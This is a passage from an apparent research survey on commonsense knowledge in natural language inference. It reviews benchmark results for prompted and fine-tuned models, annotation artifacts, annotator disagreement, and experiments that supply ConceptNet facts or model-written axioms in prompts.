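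In *Commonsense on Demand*, Jayaweera, Yanqui and Dorr (2025) tested two models on 2,000 pairs each from SNLI and ANLI, with three examples in the prompt. The model gpt-oss-120b scored 76.8% on SNLI and 68.6% on ANLI, and Llama-3.1-70B scored 69.5% and 63.3%. BERT, fine-tuned on SNLI, had reached about 90% on that dataset years earlier. Fine-tuning teaches a model SNLI's convention that both sentences describe the same photograph, which a prompted model has to guess. This may partly explain why gpt-oss-120b leaned toward neutral and recognized only 47.5% of SNLI's contradictions.

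Small prompted models vary widely on MultiNLI. OLMo 3 7B came within a point of the best score in the table. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) reports 80.9% for Gemma 2 9B but only 50.4% for Llama 3.2 3B.

Li, Yu and Li (2026) made the widest recent comparison in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* They prompted 32 models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, without examples. One of their tests, αNLI, covers commonsense explanation. The model reads two observations and chooses which of two hypotheses better explains what happened in between. A majority vote of the five most accurate models was right on 93.8% of 1,000 αNLI items, 86.9% of SNLI pairs and 73.3% of MultiNLI pairs. The original annotators had disagreed on these SNLI and MultiNLI pairs, so the last two scores are not comparable with scores on the ordinary test sets.

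*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) concludes that language models remain far from human performance on inference that depends on word meaning and knowledge of the world. The prompted models it cites for this are Llama-2 and Mistral, which are much weaker than current models. Llama-2, the better of the two, had an F-measure of 51.8. The 2026 scores don't support the paper's conclusion for current models.

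### Labels that survive without the nouns

A high score on MultiNLI is still weak evidence that a model used the knowledge a pair calls for. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed every noun from the sentences and measured how much of each model's accuracy above chance survived:

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{without nouns}} - c}{s_{\text{original}} - c}$$

Here $s$ is accuracy and $c$ is the accuracy expected from guessing, which is one third for three labels. Without nouns, the premise about the girls and the Christmas tree becomes "Two young hang on a", and no reader could use the fact that tinsel is a decoration. Yet Qwen3.8-27B kept 63% of its above-chance accuracy on MultiNLI, so it still labelled about two thirds of the pairs correctly.

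Every system that answered directly kept 36% to 72% on MultiNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, kept about the same share on both (43% and 38%).

The models might have memorized MultiNLI, since it has been online for years. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched OLMo's public pretraining data for the premises, and models lost as much accuracy on pairs whose premise was in the data as on the others. The new pairs are better evidence, because no model could have memorized them. Without nouns, all eight models kept more accuracy on the pairs in MultiNLI's style (50% to 75%) than on those without giveaway words (37% to 57%). When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept only nouns and verbs, which removes words such as "not" and "never", all seven models they tested this way kept more accuracy on the pairs without giveaway words.

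This is the clearest retest of a 2018 finding on 2026 models. The annotation artifacts that Gururangan and colleagues found in crowd-written hypotheses still raise scores, even for models never trained on the task. But the same models scored 93% to 98% on complete pairs without the known artifacts, so they can evidently draw the inference without them.

### Having a fact and applying it

A model can get a commonsense pair wrong because it lacks the relevant fact. If nothing in its training connected tinsel with decorations, it cannot infer "decorating" from "hang tinsel", and a knowledge graph could help. A model can also answer correctly when asked whether tinsel is a decoration, yet fail to use that fact when labeling the pair. Or it can rely on a fact it has learned when the premise should determine the label. Adding facts would not fix either of the last two problems, and it could make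 the last one worse.

Zhou, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *RICA*, tested whether models apply simple rules when the wording changes. They took facts from ConceptNet and from ATOMIC, a graph of everyday causes and effects, and turned them into about 43,000 axioms. They wrote each axiom as a logical rule, for example

$$\text{Rel}(A, B, \text{lawyer}) \rightarrow \text{More}\big(\text{Prop}(A, \text{knows law}),\ \text{Prop}(B, \text{knows law})\big)$$

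which says that if A is B's lawyer, A knows more law than B. A program then replaced A and B with made-up words, so that a model couldn't rely on a remembered sentence about, say, elephants and thimbles. In one item, a "prindag" is lighter than a "fluberg", and the model has to choose whether the prindag should float "more" or "less" than the fluberg.

People also reworded 80 axioms by hand, using antonyms, negations, paraphrases and combinations of these, which gave about 1,600 statements. For example, if a prindag is smaller than a fluberg, the prindag is more likely to fit into the fluberg and less likely to contain it, and the fluberg is less likely to fit into the prindag.

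Without training on these statements, BERT, RoBERTa, BART, GPT-2 and ERNIE all scored about 50%, the same as guessing. ERNIE's extra knowledge about entities made no difference. People who had not seen the statements before got 91.7% right by majority vote.

After training on several thousand program-generated statements, RoBERTa and ERNIE reached nearly 90% accuracy on new statements of the same kind. On the hand-written variants, every model stayed near 50%, even after training on 100,000 statements, apparently because the models had learned the style of the training sentences.

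Part of the failure had little to do with commonsense. Before training, the models strongly preferred positive words such as "more" and "easier" to "less" and "harder", and the positive words are about five times as common in Google's book data. A model that always picks the positive word scores exactly 50% on a balanced test, whatever facts it has learned. Training reduced this preference in some models but did not raise their scores on the hand-written variants.

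RICA doesn't test the underlying facts separately, so it can't distinguish a missing fact from one that a model failed to apply. All five models date from 2018 or 2019. Given the αNLI scores, a 2026 model probably wouldn't still guess on such simple rules, but αNLI doesn't systematically reword its items, so it doesn't retest the part that proved hardest.

### Answers from memory instead of the premise

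McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, studied the opposite problem, in which a model labels a hypothesis as entailed because the same claim appeared in its training data. The rules of the early entailment contests forbade relying on outside knowledge in this way, as the RTE-5 pair about Henan and Shandong illustrates.

McKenna and colleagues used pairs of short statements that relate the same two names in different ways. "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", but the reverse doesn't hold, since a company can own something it built. Both statements are well known to be true, so a model that answers from memory will accept both inferences and get the reverse one wrong.

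McKenna and colleagues first asked a model to label each hypothesis true, false or unknown without showing it the premise. They then replaced the relation in every premise with a random one. For example, the hypothesis that George Bush is a politician from Texas was now paired with the premise that he resided in Texas. Almost none of the new premises entail their hypotheses, so nearly every answer of "entailment" is an error.

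GPT-3.5 made this error on 41.3% of the pairs whose hypothesis it had called true, and on 18.8% of the others. Across the three models, the error was 1.9 to 2.2 times as likely when the model took the hypothesis to be true. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true lowered these rates only to 39.0% and 17.6%. A hand check found that 9.6% of the random premises did entail the hypothesis by accident, so the error rates are somewhat too high, but these accidental entailments are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

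McKenna and colleagues also compared the original pairs on which memory points to the right label with those on which it points to the wrong one. On their scale, 0 is random and 100 is perfect:

| Model | Memory agrees with the label | Memory disagrees | Agrees, names hidden | Disagrees, names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 52.1 | 34.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 67.1 | 18.8 |
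| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 58.1 | 46.6 |

The last two columns show the results when names were replaced with labels such as "location X". This narrowed the gap for all three models, which supports the idea that names help a model retrieve text it was trained on. Swapping in other real names had a similar effect. GPT-3.5 recognized 92.3% of the entailments with the original names, 66.5% with rare names and 55.3% with common ones, although the inference was the same each time.

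Hiding the names made another bias clearer. The models wrongly answered "entailment" 1.6 to 2.0 times as often when the premise used a rarer expression than the hypothesis. Relying on word frequency often gives the right answer in ordinary text, because specific words tend to be rarer than the general words they entail, as with sprinting and running. But it misleads a model when the two expressions are unrelated.

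This dependence on memory resembles the hypothesis-only shortcut, but *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) notes that it comes from pretraining, while the shortcut comes from a dataset's wording. Cleaning up that wording would therefore not remove the dependence on memory.

McKenna and colleagues found a similar drop for GPT-4 in a smaller experiment. Nobody seems to have repeated the random-premise test on a model from 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent evidence is from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, who gave six models 1,519 yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset that supplies passages of evidence with each question. When they removed the passages, the models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance. A model that barely needs the evidence can score well on such a test when its knowledge is right, so the score doesn't show whether it would follow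 a passage that contradicted what it had learned.

One ANLI pair shows this kind of conflict in a model from 2024 or 2025. The premise is a set of instructions that defines immediate family as a parent, guardian, grandparents or spouse, and the hypothesis is that immediate family includes siblings. In experiments by Jayaweera and colleagues, a model correctly answered "contradiction" from the premise and hypothesis alone. When it first generated the general statement that siblings usually count as immediate family, it changed its answer to "neutral". The general statement is true, but the model should have followed the premise's definition.

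### Failures on very simple sentences

Models also misjudge pairs that require no outside knowledge. In *Simple but Challenging*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa on SNLI or MultiNLI, then tested them on tens of thousands of pairs built from short templates, all intended to be neutral. The models scored below 28.3% on single sentences and below 35.4% when the premise joined two statements with "and".

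On single sentences, the models mostly answered contradiction. For instance, they labelled "The apple is expensive" as contradicting "The banana is expensive". This follows from SNLI's convention that both sentences describe the same scene, under which the apple and the banana would have to be the same fruit. Five people who labelled a sample of the pairs after seeing examples from SNLI and MultiNLI mostly chose neutral, so the models had applied the convention more broadly than people do. However, "error" is a strong word for these answers, because the training data encouraged them.

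Some of the mistakes on joined sentences are errors under any convention. Given a premise about an expensive apple and a sweet orange, BERT and RoBERTa accepted the hypothesis that the apple is sweet, attaching the property to the wrong fruit.

Luo and colleagues then added 6,000 template examples with balanced labels to the training data, about 1% of SNLI's size or 1.5% of MultiNLI's. Accuracy on the template test rose to nearly 100%, and accuracy on the original datasets stayed high. On harder pairs made by recombining real sentences from SNLI and MultiNLI, accuracy rose by up to 56.9 points, although a few models got worse on one part of that test. So few examples are unlikely to have taught the models to match subjects with properties, so the models probably already had this ability and the original training data had not required them to use it.

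All the test labels are neutral, so a model that always answered neutral would score 100%. A prompted model biased toward neutral would probably do well for that reason alone. A high score from a 2026 model would therefore mean little unless the test also included matching entailments and contradictions.

### Pairs without a single right label

Even a model with all the relevant facts would miss some labels, because the people who assign them make different background assumptions. In *Annotation Difficulties in Natural Language Inference*, Kalouli, Real and colleagues (2021) gave nine graduate students 100 pairs from SNLI and SICK, a smaller dataset. The researchers had judged half of the pairs clear-cut and half controversial. In one controversial pair, the premise is "A woman is making a clay pot" and the hypothesis is "An artist is sculpting with clay". The label depends on whether everybody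 who makes something from clay is an artist, which no dictionary or knowledge graph settles.

The students worked in three groups of three with different instructions. Higher scores mean closer agreement within a group:

| Instructions | Clear-cut pairs | Controversial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI's | 72.1 | 51.9 |
| Improved instructions with rules for doubtful cases | 76.7 | 52.5 |
| Only a definition of the labels | 50.8 | 38.9 |

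Clear instructions helped, especially on the clear-cut pairs, but the controversial pairs remained well behind the clear-cut ones in every group. The group with almost no instructions rated the task easiest and agreed least. Each group had only three people, so the figures are rough.

A larger resource, ChaosNLI, has 100 labels for each pair. Its SNLI and MultiNLI pairs are those on which only three of the five original annotators agreed. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, used 3,113 of them to test whether words such as "not", "every" and "most" cause the disagreement, since these words change which inferences are valid. Hypotheses with such words attracted slightly more disagreement, but logical structure explained only a few percent of the differences in disagreement between pairs.

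In one of Choi's examples, people disagreed even though the pair contains no logical trap. The premise is "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful", and the hypothesis is "Some Tourist Information offices are very unhelpful". Of 100 people, 49 chose neutral, 26 contradiction and 25 entailment. Someone who takes "can be" to imply "but not always", and who has dealt with a bad office, will think the hypothesis very likely true. Someone who reads the premise as general praise will think it conflicts with the hypothesis. A strict reader will say that the premise leaves the question open. A model that answered entailment would be marked wrong, although a quarter of the people chose that label and commonsense can justify it.

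The share of people choosing each label also gives a measure of disagreement. If the shares for a pair are $h_E$, $h_N$ and $h_C$, two people picked at random give different labels with probability

$$1 - (h_E^2 + h_N^2 + h_C^2)$$

For the tourist offices, this measure of disagreement is $1 - (0.25^2 + 0.49^2 + 0.26^2) = 0.63$, or 63%. Figures in the paper by Li and colleagues imply an average of about 45% for their MultiNLI pairs, 34% for SNLI and 17% for αNLI. The five-model vote scored higher on the datasets where people disagreed less, with 73% on MultiNLI, 87% on SNLI and 94% on αNLI.

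These averages also limit how often one person can match the majority, because the share of people who choose the most popular label is never more than the square root of the sum of squared shares. The average person therefore matches the majority on at most about 74% of MultiNLI pairs, 81% of SNLI pairs and 91% of αNLI items. A vote of five models exceeded that limit on SNLI and αNLI. A vote of five people would also beat a single person, so this doesn't show that the models are better judges. But it suggests that missing commonsense explains few of the remaining errors on those two datasets.

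Language models are much worse at reproducing how people divide. Li and colleagues compared the spread of labels from all 32 models with the spread among the 100 people. The models came only as close as 2.3 randomly chosen people would for MultiNLI, 3.8 for SNLI and 3.4 for αNLI. The models also tend to misjudge the same pairs, so 32 models amount to only about two independent votes on whether a label is right. Similar training text could cause this, and so could pairs whose majority label is doubtful.

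Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, argue for identifying ambiguous pairs before assigning any label. Their system would detect that a sentence has several readings, classify the kind of ambiguity, write out each reading and label each one separately. "John likes Mary" seems to contradict "John doesn't know Mary", but the pair is neutral if John admires her from a distance, as he might a celebrity. In another pair, the premise is that an organization hopes to add 25 or 35 people when its new building opens, and the hypothesis is that it already has a waiting list. Readers who think hoping for such a precise number implies a list choose entailment, and the others choose neutral.

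Jayaweera and Dorr separate ambiguity in the text from vague instructions and from differences between annotators, and treat only the first as reliable evidence that a text has more than one legitimate reading. They also accept that some disagreement is error, as when annotators choose entailment just because two sentences share many words. In practice, it is hard to tell whether a disagreement comes from the text or the reader. For example, whether 25 or 35 expected people suggest a waiting list depends as much on what a reader assumes about organizations as on the wording. Jayaweera and Dorr acknowledge that no established method separates these causes, and that no dataset yet labels inference pairs by type of ambiguity.

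## 2024–2026: putting commonsense knowledge into the prompt

A researcher can give a language model a fact by adding a line to its prompt. For the pair about the Christmas tree, the line might be "Tinsel is a decoration". The model needs no further training to use it. Earlier systems such as ExBERT also took facts written as sentences, but their developers had to train a network to use them.

Putting the facts in the prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, so neither extra layers nor chance differences between training runs can explain a change in its score, as they could have in the earlier experiments. But the prompt with the facts often differs from the plain one in other ways, such as its instructions or examples, and some methods ask the model several times and combine the answers. Each of these can raise accuracy even if the facts are useless.

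### Sorting ConceptNet's relations by what they imply

In *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference* (2026; journal version 2025), Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez gave ConceptNet relations to six small language models. They argue that a model needs to know only whether replacing the premise's word with the hypothesis's word preserves the meaning, not the exact relation between the two words. Replacing "dog" with "animal" preserves it, but replacing "animal" with "dog" or "dog" with "cat" does not.

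Their program parses both sentences and extracts the nouns and verbs with their modifiers. It then looks up how each item in the premise relates to each item in the hypothesis, and sorts the relations into four groups:

| Group | The hypothesis's word is | Example (premise, hypothesis) | Label the prompt links to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More general, or equivalent | dog, animal | Entailment |
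| 2 | Opposite, or a different thing of the same kind | dog, cat | Contradiction |
| 3 | More specific | animal, dog | Neutral |
| 4 | Not linked to anything in the premise | – | None |

Group 1 has the strictest rule. Let $e^p$ and $e^h$ be a noun or verb from the premise and one from the hypothesis, and let $\alpha_k^p$ and $\alpha_j^h$ be their modifiers. If $\uparrow$ means "has the more general word" and $\equiv$ means "is equivalent to", the two items belong in group 1 when

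$$(e^p \uparrow e^h \ \text{or}\ e^p \equiv e^h) \quad\text{and}\quad (\alpha_k^p \uparrow \alpha_j^h \ \text{or}\ \alpha_k^p \equiv \alpha_j^h)\ \text{for all } k, j$$

Taken literally, this would keep "long white shirt" and "white shirt" out of group 1, because "long" is neither equivalent to "white" nor a kind of white. The program presumably requires only that each modifier in the hypothesis has a match. For groups 2 and 3, a single mismatch in the noun, the verb or any modifier is enough.

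When ConceptNet has no direct link between two words, the program looks for a concept that connects them. For each word it collects the more general, more specific, equivalent and opposite concepts. Pairing the four sets for one word with the four for the other gives 16 combinations, of which Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez accept nine. If some concept is more general than both words, the pair goes into group 2, as wheat and corn would because both are cereals. If a concept is more general than the premise's word and more specific than the hypothesis's word, the pair goes into group 1, so the program can link Stockholm to Europe through Sweden. BiCAM could not combine facts like this because it processed one triple at a time.

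The retrieved relations are still noisy, as one of the paper's examples shows. The premise is that an old man in a long-sleeved white shirt is walking to work in a big city, and the hypothesis is that he is wearing shorts and a T-shirt as he jogs. Group 2 contains the useful fact that walking is distinct from jogging, but it also lists the shirt as distinct from shorts, although the man could wear both. Group 1 includes the false claim that the long-sleeved white shirt is a T-shirt, which suggests the wrong label. Group 3, meant for more specific words, contains only a RelatedTo link between the shirt and "wear".

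### Four prompts and a decision tree

Each group goes into a separate prompt with its definition and the two sentences, so the model labels every pair four times. The definitions also give the model likely labels. Group 1's relations "usually correspond to Entailment", group 2's often indicate contradiction, and group 3's typically correspond to neutral. The examples in these definitions contain a mistake that could confuse a model. The first word of a triple is defined as coming from the premise, but the explanation of (dog, hyperonym, animal) puts "dog" in the hypothesis.

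Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez tried three ways of combining the four answers into one. On SICK, a majority vote did about as well as asking once without any facts, or worse, and a weighted vote helped a little. A decision tree, which is a set of if-then rules learned from examples, did best, so they used it in the full system. One rule might be to answer contradiction if the model chose contradiction with group 2 and neutral with group 1. Learning such rules requires extra labelled pairs from each dataset.

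They drew ten random samples from each of four datasets, with the same number of pairs for each label. Each cell gives a model's average accuracy in per cent, first when given only the two sentences and then with the full system. "n.s." marks differences that were not statistically significant.

| Model | SNLI | SICK | SciTail | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 63.1 → 74.7 | 80.5 → 86.2 | 66.4 → 78.0 | 76.2 → 81.3 |
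| Llama 3.2 | 61.5 → 69.8 | 67.0 → 78.2 | 61.7 → 71.2 | 73.2 → 75.5 |
| Gemma 2 | 73.6 → 78.9 | 85.5 → 89.2 | 79.1 → 83.6 | 88.1 → 88.4 (n.s.) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 65.3 → 67.3 | 76.5 → 84.3 | 73.5 → 79.8 | 74.6 → 74.5 (n.s.) |
| Phi-3 | 76.3 → 83.2 | 83.4 → 85.0 (n.s.) | 81.2 → 84.2 | 85.8 → 85.4 (n.s.) |
| Phi-3 medium | 87.4 → 87.8 (n.s.) | 74.0 → 81.6 | 76.3 → 80.4 | 87.5 → 88.3 (n.s.) |

The system raised accuracy significantly in 18 of the 24 comparisons, by as much as 11.6 points. The gains were largest where a model's initial accuracy was low. In the five cases where a model already scored above 85%, only one gain, Gemma 2's on SICK, was significant.

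Even the improved scores are modest compared with those of fine-tuned models. The best SciTail result, 84.2%, is close to the score match-LSTM reached in 2018 without a graph, although the samples here have a different balance of labels.

### Plain triples on the diagnostic set

Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez also tested simpler ways of supplying the facts, using the 1,104 diagnostic pairs that accompany the GLUE tasks, labeled here as entailment or not-entailment. *GLUE* (2018) describes a world knowledge category for what people can state as facts, such as that a strongly exothermic reaction makes the reaction media very hot. Its common sense category covers knowledge that is harder to state as facts, such as a basic grasp of physical and social dynamics. Lauscher and colleagues had found that ConceptNet mostly offers world knowledge.

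| What the model received | Llama 3.2 | Phi-3 medium |
|---|---|---|
| Only the two sentences | 59.98% | 76.81% |
| Plain ConceptNet triples | 59.78% | 77.26% |
| The grouped relations in a single prompt | 61.50% | 77.35% |
| Four prompts and the decision tree | 63.49% | 77.89% |
| Always answering "not entailment" | 58.33% | 58.33% |

With plain triples, Llama 3.2 got about two fewer of the 1,104 pairs right, and Phi-3 medium got about five more. Putting the grouped relations into one prompt raised Llama's accuracy by 1.5 points, and the full system raised it by 3.5.

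The full system corrected 26.2% of Llama's errors (roughly 116 pairs) but changed 11.5% of its correct answers to wrong ones (roughly 76 pairs), a net gain of about 40 pairs. For Phi-3 medium, it corrected about 37 pairs and got about 25 newly wrong, a difference that chance could explain.

Much of Llama's gain seems to come from correcting a bias toward answering "entailment". The published accuracy and F-measures imply that Llama alone gave that answer for about 71% of the pairs, although it is correct for only 42%. With the full system, the share fell to about 57%. Accuracy rose from 41% to 56% on the not-entailment pairs but fell from 87% to 74% on the entailment pairs. The average of these two accuracies rose by only about 1.2 points, a third of the gain in overall accuracy.

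### How much of the gain is knowledge

A tree that learns from labelled pairs can correct a bias without any facts. It can also learn a dataset's conventions, such as SNLI's assumption that both sentences describe one scene. The model alone had no labelled pairs to learn from, so the full system had an advantage unrelated to ConceptNet.

Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez argue that the tree could have found a pattern only if the groups had consistently provided useful information. But the definitions alone could create a pattern, since three of the four suggest a label. A model that answers contradiction even when the prompt hints at entailment is probably confident, and one whose answer changes with every hint probably isn't. The tree could use this difference even if the triples were random.

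The results for the separate prompts support this reading, because a gain that came directly from the facts should have appeared in the prompts that contained them. On SNLI, supplying one group at a time generally lowered accuracy, but combining the four answers with the tree raised it by up to 11.6 points. On SciTail, single groups helped most models but not the two Llama models, which gained the most from the full system.

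A control using random triples with the same definitions would show how much the relations contribute. Another useful control would train the tree on four answers to plain prompts without facts. The published comparisons include neither, so the 11.6 points are an estimate of what the whole procedure adds, and ConceptNet's share could be much smaller.

### A ConceptNet subgraph as text

*Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test of a similar kind of input. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with 0.8 billion parameters, on triples written as text. They wanted a system whose decisions people can check, so the model that predicts the label never reads the original sentences.

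One language model splits each sentence into simple statements, and another converts each statement into triples using 28 of ConceptNet's relations. The program then adds facts from ConceptNet itself, mainly links of one or two steps between words found only in the premise and words found only in the hypothesis. It keeps at most 80 of these facts and limits how many a common word such as "man" can contribute.

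In one pair, the premise is that two young girls are playing soccer in a park while their coach watches, and the hypothesis is that the children are outdoors. The premise's triples include neither children nor the outdoors. ConceptNet supplies (girl, IsA, child) and (park, AtLocation, outdoors), which together connect the premise to the hypothesis. An outside graph should help on pairs like this.

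On the whole SNLI test set, however, the ConceptNet facts made no visible difference. The model scored 89.2% with them and 89.5% without them. Three training runs with the facts ranged from 89.2% to 90.4%, so the 0.3-point gap is well within the variation between runs. Boufouss and colleagues trained a separate model without the facts, which is a fairer test than deleting them only at test time.

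They explain that SNLI's premises and hypotheses share most of their words, which leaves little for ConceptNet to connect. The language model may also have learned from ordinary text that girls are children. They did not repeat the comparison on ANLI, where they expect ConceptNet's links to matter more because its writers tried to avoid shared words.

Their other results suggest a limit on what triples can supply in any prompt. These are accuracies for the same model fine-tuned on ordinary text and on triples:

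| Test | Sentences | Triples, including ConceptNet's |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 91.6% | 89.7% |
| ANLI, round one | 70.4% | 56.5% |
| ANLI, round two | 57.2% | 46.2% |
| ANLI, round three | 55.3% | 46.3% |

Converting the text to triples lowers scores by two points on captions and by 9 to 14 on ANLI. Adding about 600,000 training pairs from other datasets hardly narrowed the gap. The 28 relations cannot express many distinctions. "Since 1953" and "in 1953" become the same triple, and the format has no good way to represent "taller than", "at least three" or what somebody believes. A commonsense fact that depends on such a distinction would also lose it when converted to a triple.

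Both this study and the one by Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez used small models. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of knowledge-graph facts on inference pairs with the large models of 2026.

### Axioms that the model writes itself

Jayaweera and colleagues asked the language model to write the missing fact instead of using a graph. They call each fact an axiom, a one-sentence statement of something most people take for granted. For example, the premise describes a woman with a green headscarf, a blue shirt and a very big grin, and the hypothesis is that she has been shot. The axiom, which no single ConceptNet triple could state, is that somebody who has been shot would typically show signs of injury or distress, not a big grin.

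They tested Llama-3.1-70B and gpt-oss-120b on 2,000 pairs each from SNLI and ANLI. They first asked the model for the commonsense knowledge needed to relate the two sentences in a pair. In a new session, they gave it the pair with that knowledge and asked for the label. For comparison, they also asked for the label directly, followed by a one-sentence explanation. They ran each prompt five times and averaged the results.

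The axiom comes from the same model that uses it, so the method adds no outside information. If it helps, the model must have already had the knowledge but failed to apply it when it answered directly. The model also sees the hypothesis when it writes the axiom, so it can build the conclusion into it. In one SNLI pair, a person in orange clothing "rests above a metro entrance", and the hypothesis is that someone is standing near a metro station. Asked directly, the model answered neutral, reasoning that the person is above the entrance and not near it. Given the axiom that somebody who rests beside or over the entrance to a metro is probably close to a station, it correctly answered entailment. This axiom restates the inference for this pair and is hardly a general truth that the model had overlooked. It also ignores the difference between resting and standing.

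### The lean towards neutral

Supplying an axiom for every pair raised overall accuracy in two of the four settings and lowered it in the other two. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent without and with axioms:

| Dataset and model | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, Llama-3.1-70B | 94.7 → 98.4 | 61.4 → 65.5 | 53.1 → 29.9 | 70.4 → 65.4 |
| SNLI, gpt-oss-120b | 88.5 → 93.5 | 51.1 → 69.1 | 93.8 → 72.6 | 78.1 → 78.8 |
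| ANLI, Llama-3.1-70B | 73.1 → 82.8 | 76.1 → 65.2 | 38.3 → 39.6 | 62.5 → 63.5 |
| ANLI, gpt-oss-120b | 69.4 → 79.9 | 69.2 → 77.3 | 68.0 → 42.4 | 68.9 → 66.8 |

These figures come from *Filling the Gap*, an earlier version of the paper. The revised version, *Commonsense on Demand*, has slightly different numbers but a similar pattern. In it, Llama's accuracy on neutral SNLI pairs fell from 57.1% to 31.5%. The scores without axioms in the previous section also come from the revised version.

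In *Filling the Gap*, the prompt with the axiom also contains one worked example, while the direct prompt has none, so some of the difference between the columns may come from the example.

Jayaweera and colleagues conclude that both models tend to answer neutral when they lack context, and that axioms help them choose another label. This fits gpt-oss-120b's results on SNLI, where it recognized nearly all the neutral pairs but only half of the contradictions. Besides SNLI's unstated convention that both sentences describe the same scene, part of the reason may be that the direct prompt reserves entailment and contradiction for hypotheses that are "definitely" correct or incorrect.

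The conclusion fits Llama less well. Even without axioms, neutral was its weakest label on both datasets, at 53.1% and 38.3%, so it was already missing many neutral pairs. Jayaweera and colleagues also point out that in most cases where an axiom led to the right label, the model had answered neutral without it. But the same pattern would appear if axioms mainly moved answers away from neutral, whether or not the axioms were informative.

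Axioms made the models more accurate on entailments in all four settings and much less accurate on neutral pairs in three. The prompt's wording may explain this. The models were told to give the knowledge "necessary to understand the relationship" between the sentences, which implies that such knowledge exists. For a neutral pair, often no fact settles the matter, and a model that has to supply one will tend to link the sentences.

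In one such pair, the premise is that a woman stands behind a girl and helps her with an experiment, and the hypothesis is that a mother is helping her child complete the experiment. The model correctly answered neutral without an axiom, but it answered entailment when given the axiom that mothers are typically women who help their children by supporting or guiding them. The axiom is true, but the model applied it backwards, since a woman who helps a child need not be the child's mother. The mistake resembles inferring "dog" from "animal", and it is especially harmful on SNLI because crowd workers often made a hypothesis neutral by adding a detail.

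An axiom can also lead a model to the expected label through doubtful reasoning. One ANLI premise reports that Maurice Généreux, a Canadian doctor, was convicted in 1998 of prescribing medication that two patients used to kill themselves. He was the first North American doctor convicted of assisting a suicide, and Jack Kevorkian was the next, in 1999. The hypothesis is that Kevorkian's actions influenced Généreux. The model wrote that nobody can be influenced by actions that happened after their own, and answered contradiction, which matches the dataset's label. But 1999 is the year of Kevorkian's conviction, and he had been helping patients to die since 1990. The direct answer, neutral, was the better inference because the text gives only the order of the convictions, but it counted as an error.

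### Selecting pairs with help from the label

Since axioms help on some pairs and hurt on others, Jayaweera and colleagues tried using them selectively. They asked another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate from 1 to 10 how helpful each axiom was. If $r_i$ is the rating for pair $i$ and $\theta$ is a threshold, the system's answer is

$$\text{answer}_i = \begin{cases} \text{the answer with the axiom} & \text{if } r_i \geq \theta \\ \text{the direct answer} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

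They chose the threshold on 500 of the 2,000 pairs in each dataset and applied it to the other 1,500. The best threshold was 8 for Llama on ANLI and 9 in the other settings, so the system used only axioms with very high ratings.

| Dataset and model | No axioms | Axiom for every pair | Selected axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, Llama-3.1-70B | 70.4% | 65.4% | 73.3% |
| SNLI, gpt-oss-120b | 78.1% | 78.8% | 85.0% |
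| ANLI, Llama-3.1-70B | 62.5% | 63.5% | 65.5% |
| ANLI, gpt-oss-120b | 68.9% | 66.8% | 72.3% |

Selective use of axioms beat both alternatives every time. It gained 2.9 to 6.9 points over using no axioms, and 3.87 to 8.5 points in the revised version.

However, the prompt for the rating model includes the correct label. For the mother and child, the prompt gives the answer as neutral, so the model can give a low rating to an axiom that suggests entailment. In ordinary use the correct label isn't available, so the method can't label new pairs, and the gains are a rough upper limit on what selecting these axioms could achieve in practice.

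As with ConSeqNet's oracle score, using the correct label to choose between two answers raises accuracy even when neither answer contains any added knowledge. The SNLI results look much like this effect. Based on the accuracies for each label, a judge that used the answer with the axiom for every entailment and contradiction, and the direct answer for every neutral pair, would score about 85.7% with gpt-oss-120b and 72.8% with Llama. The selected axioms did about as well, at 85.0% and 73.3%. The match is looser on ANLI, where this rule would score about 75.3% with gpt-oss-120b and 63.3% with Llama, while the selected axioms scored 72.3% and 65.5%.

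Jayaweera and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings are usually unavailable in real use, and they describe the judge as a stand-in for an ideal selector. Repeating the experiment with a judge that sees only the two sentences and the axiom would be easy, and it would show how much of the gain remains when the system has to recognize a useful axiom by its content.

An experiment that Trung Nguyen and Amartya Hatua published in 2024 has a similar weakness. According to Jayaweera and colleagues, Nguyen and Hatua took the words that annotators had highlighted in e-SNLI, the version of SNLI with human explanations, and retrieved information about them from ConceptNet and Google search summaries. This avoids much of the irrelevant material that comes from looking up every word. But the annotators saw the correct label and highlighted the words they considered essential to it, so the choice of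 words can itself reveal the label. For a new sentence pair, the program would have to find the important words itself. That was also the main unsolved problem for KGNLI, which looked up only subjects, verbs and objects.
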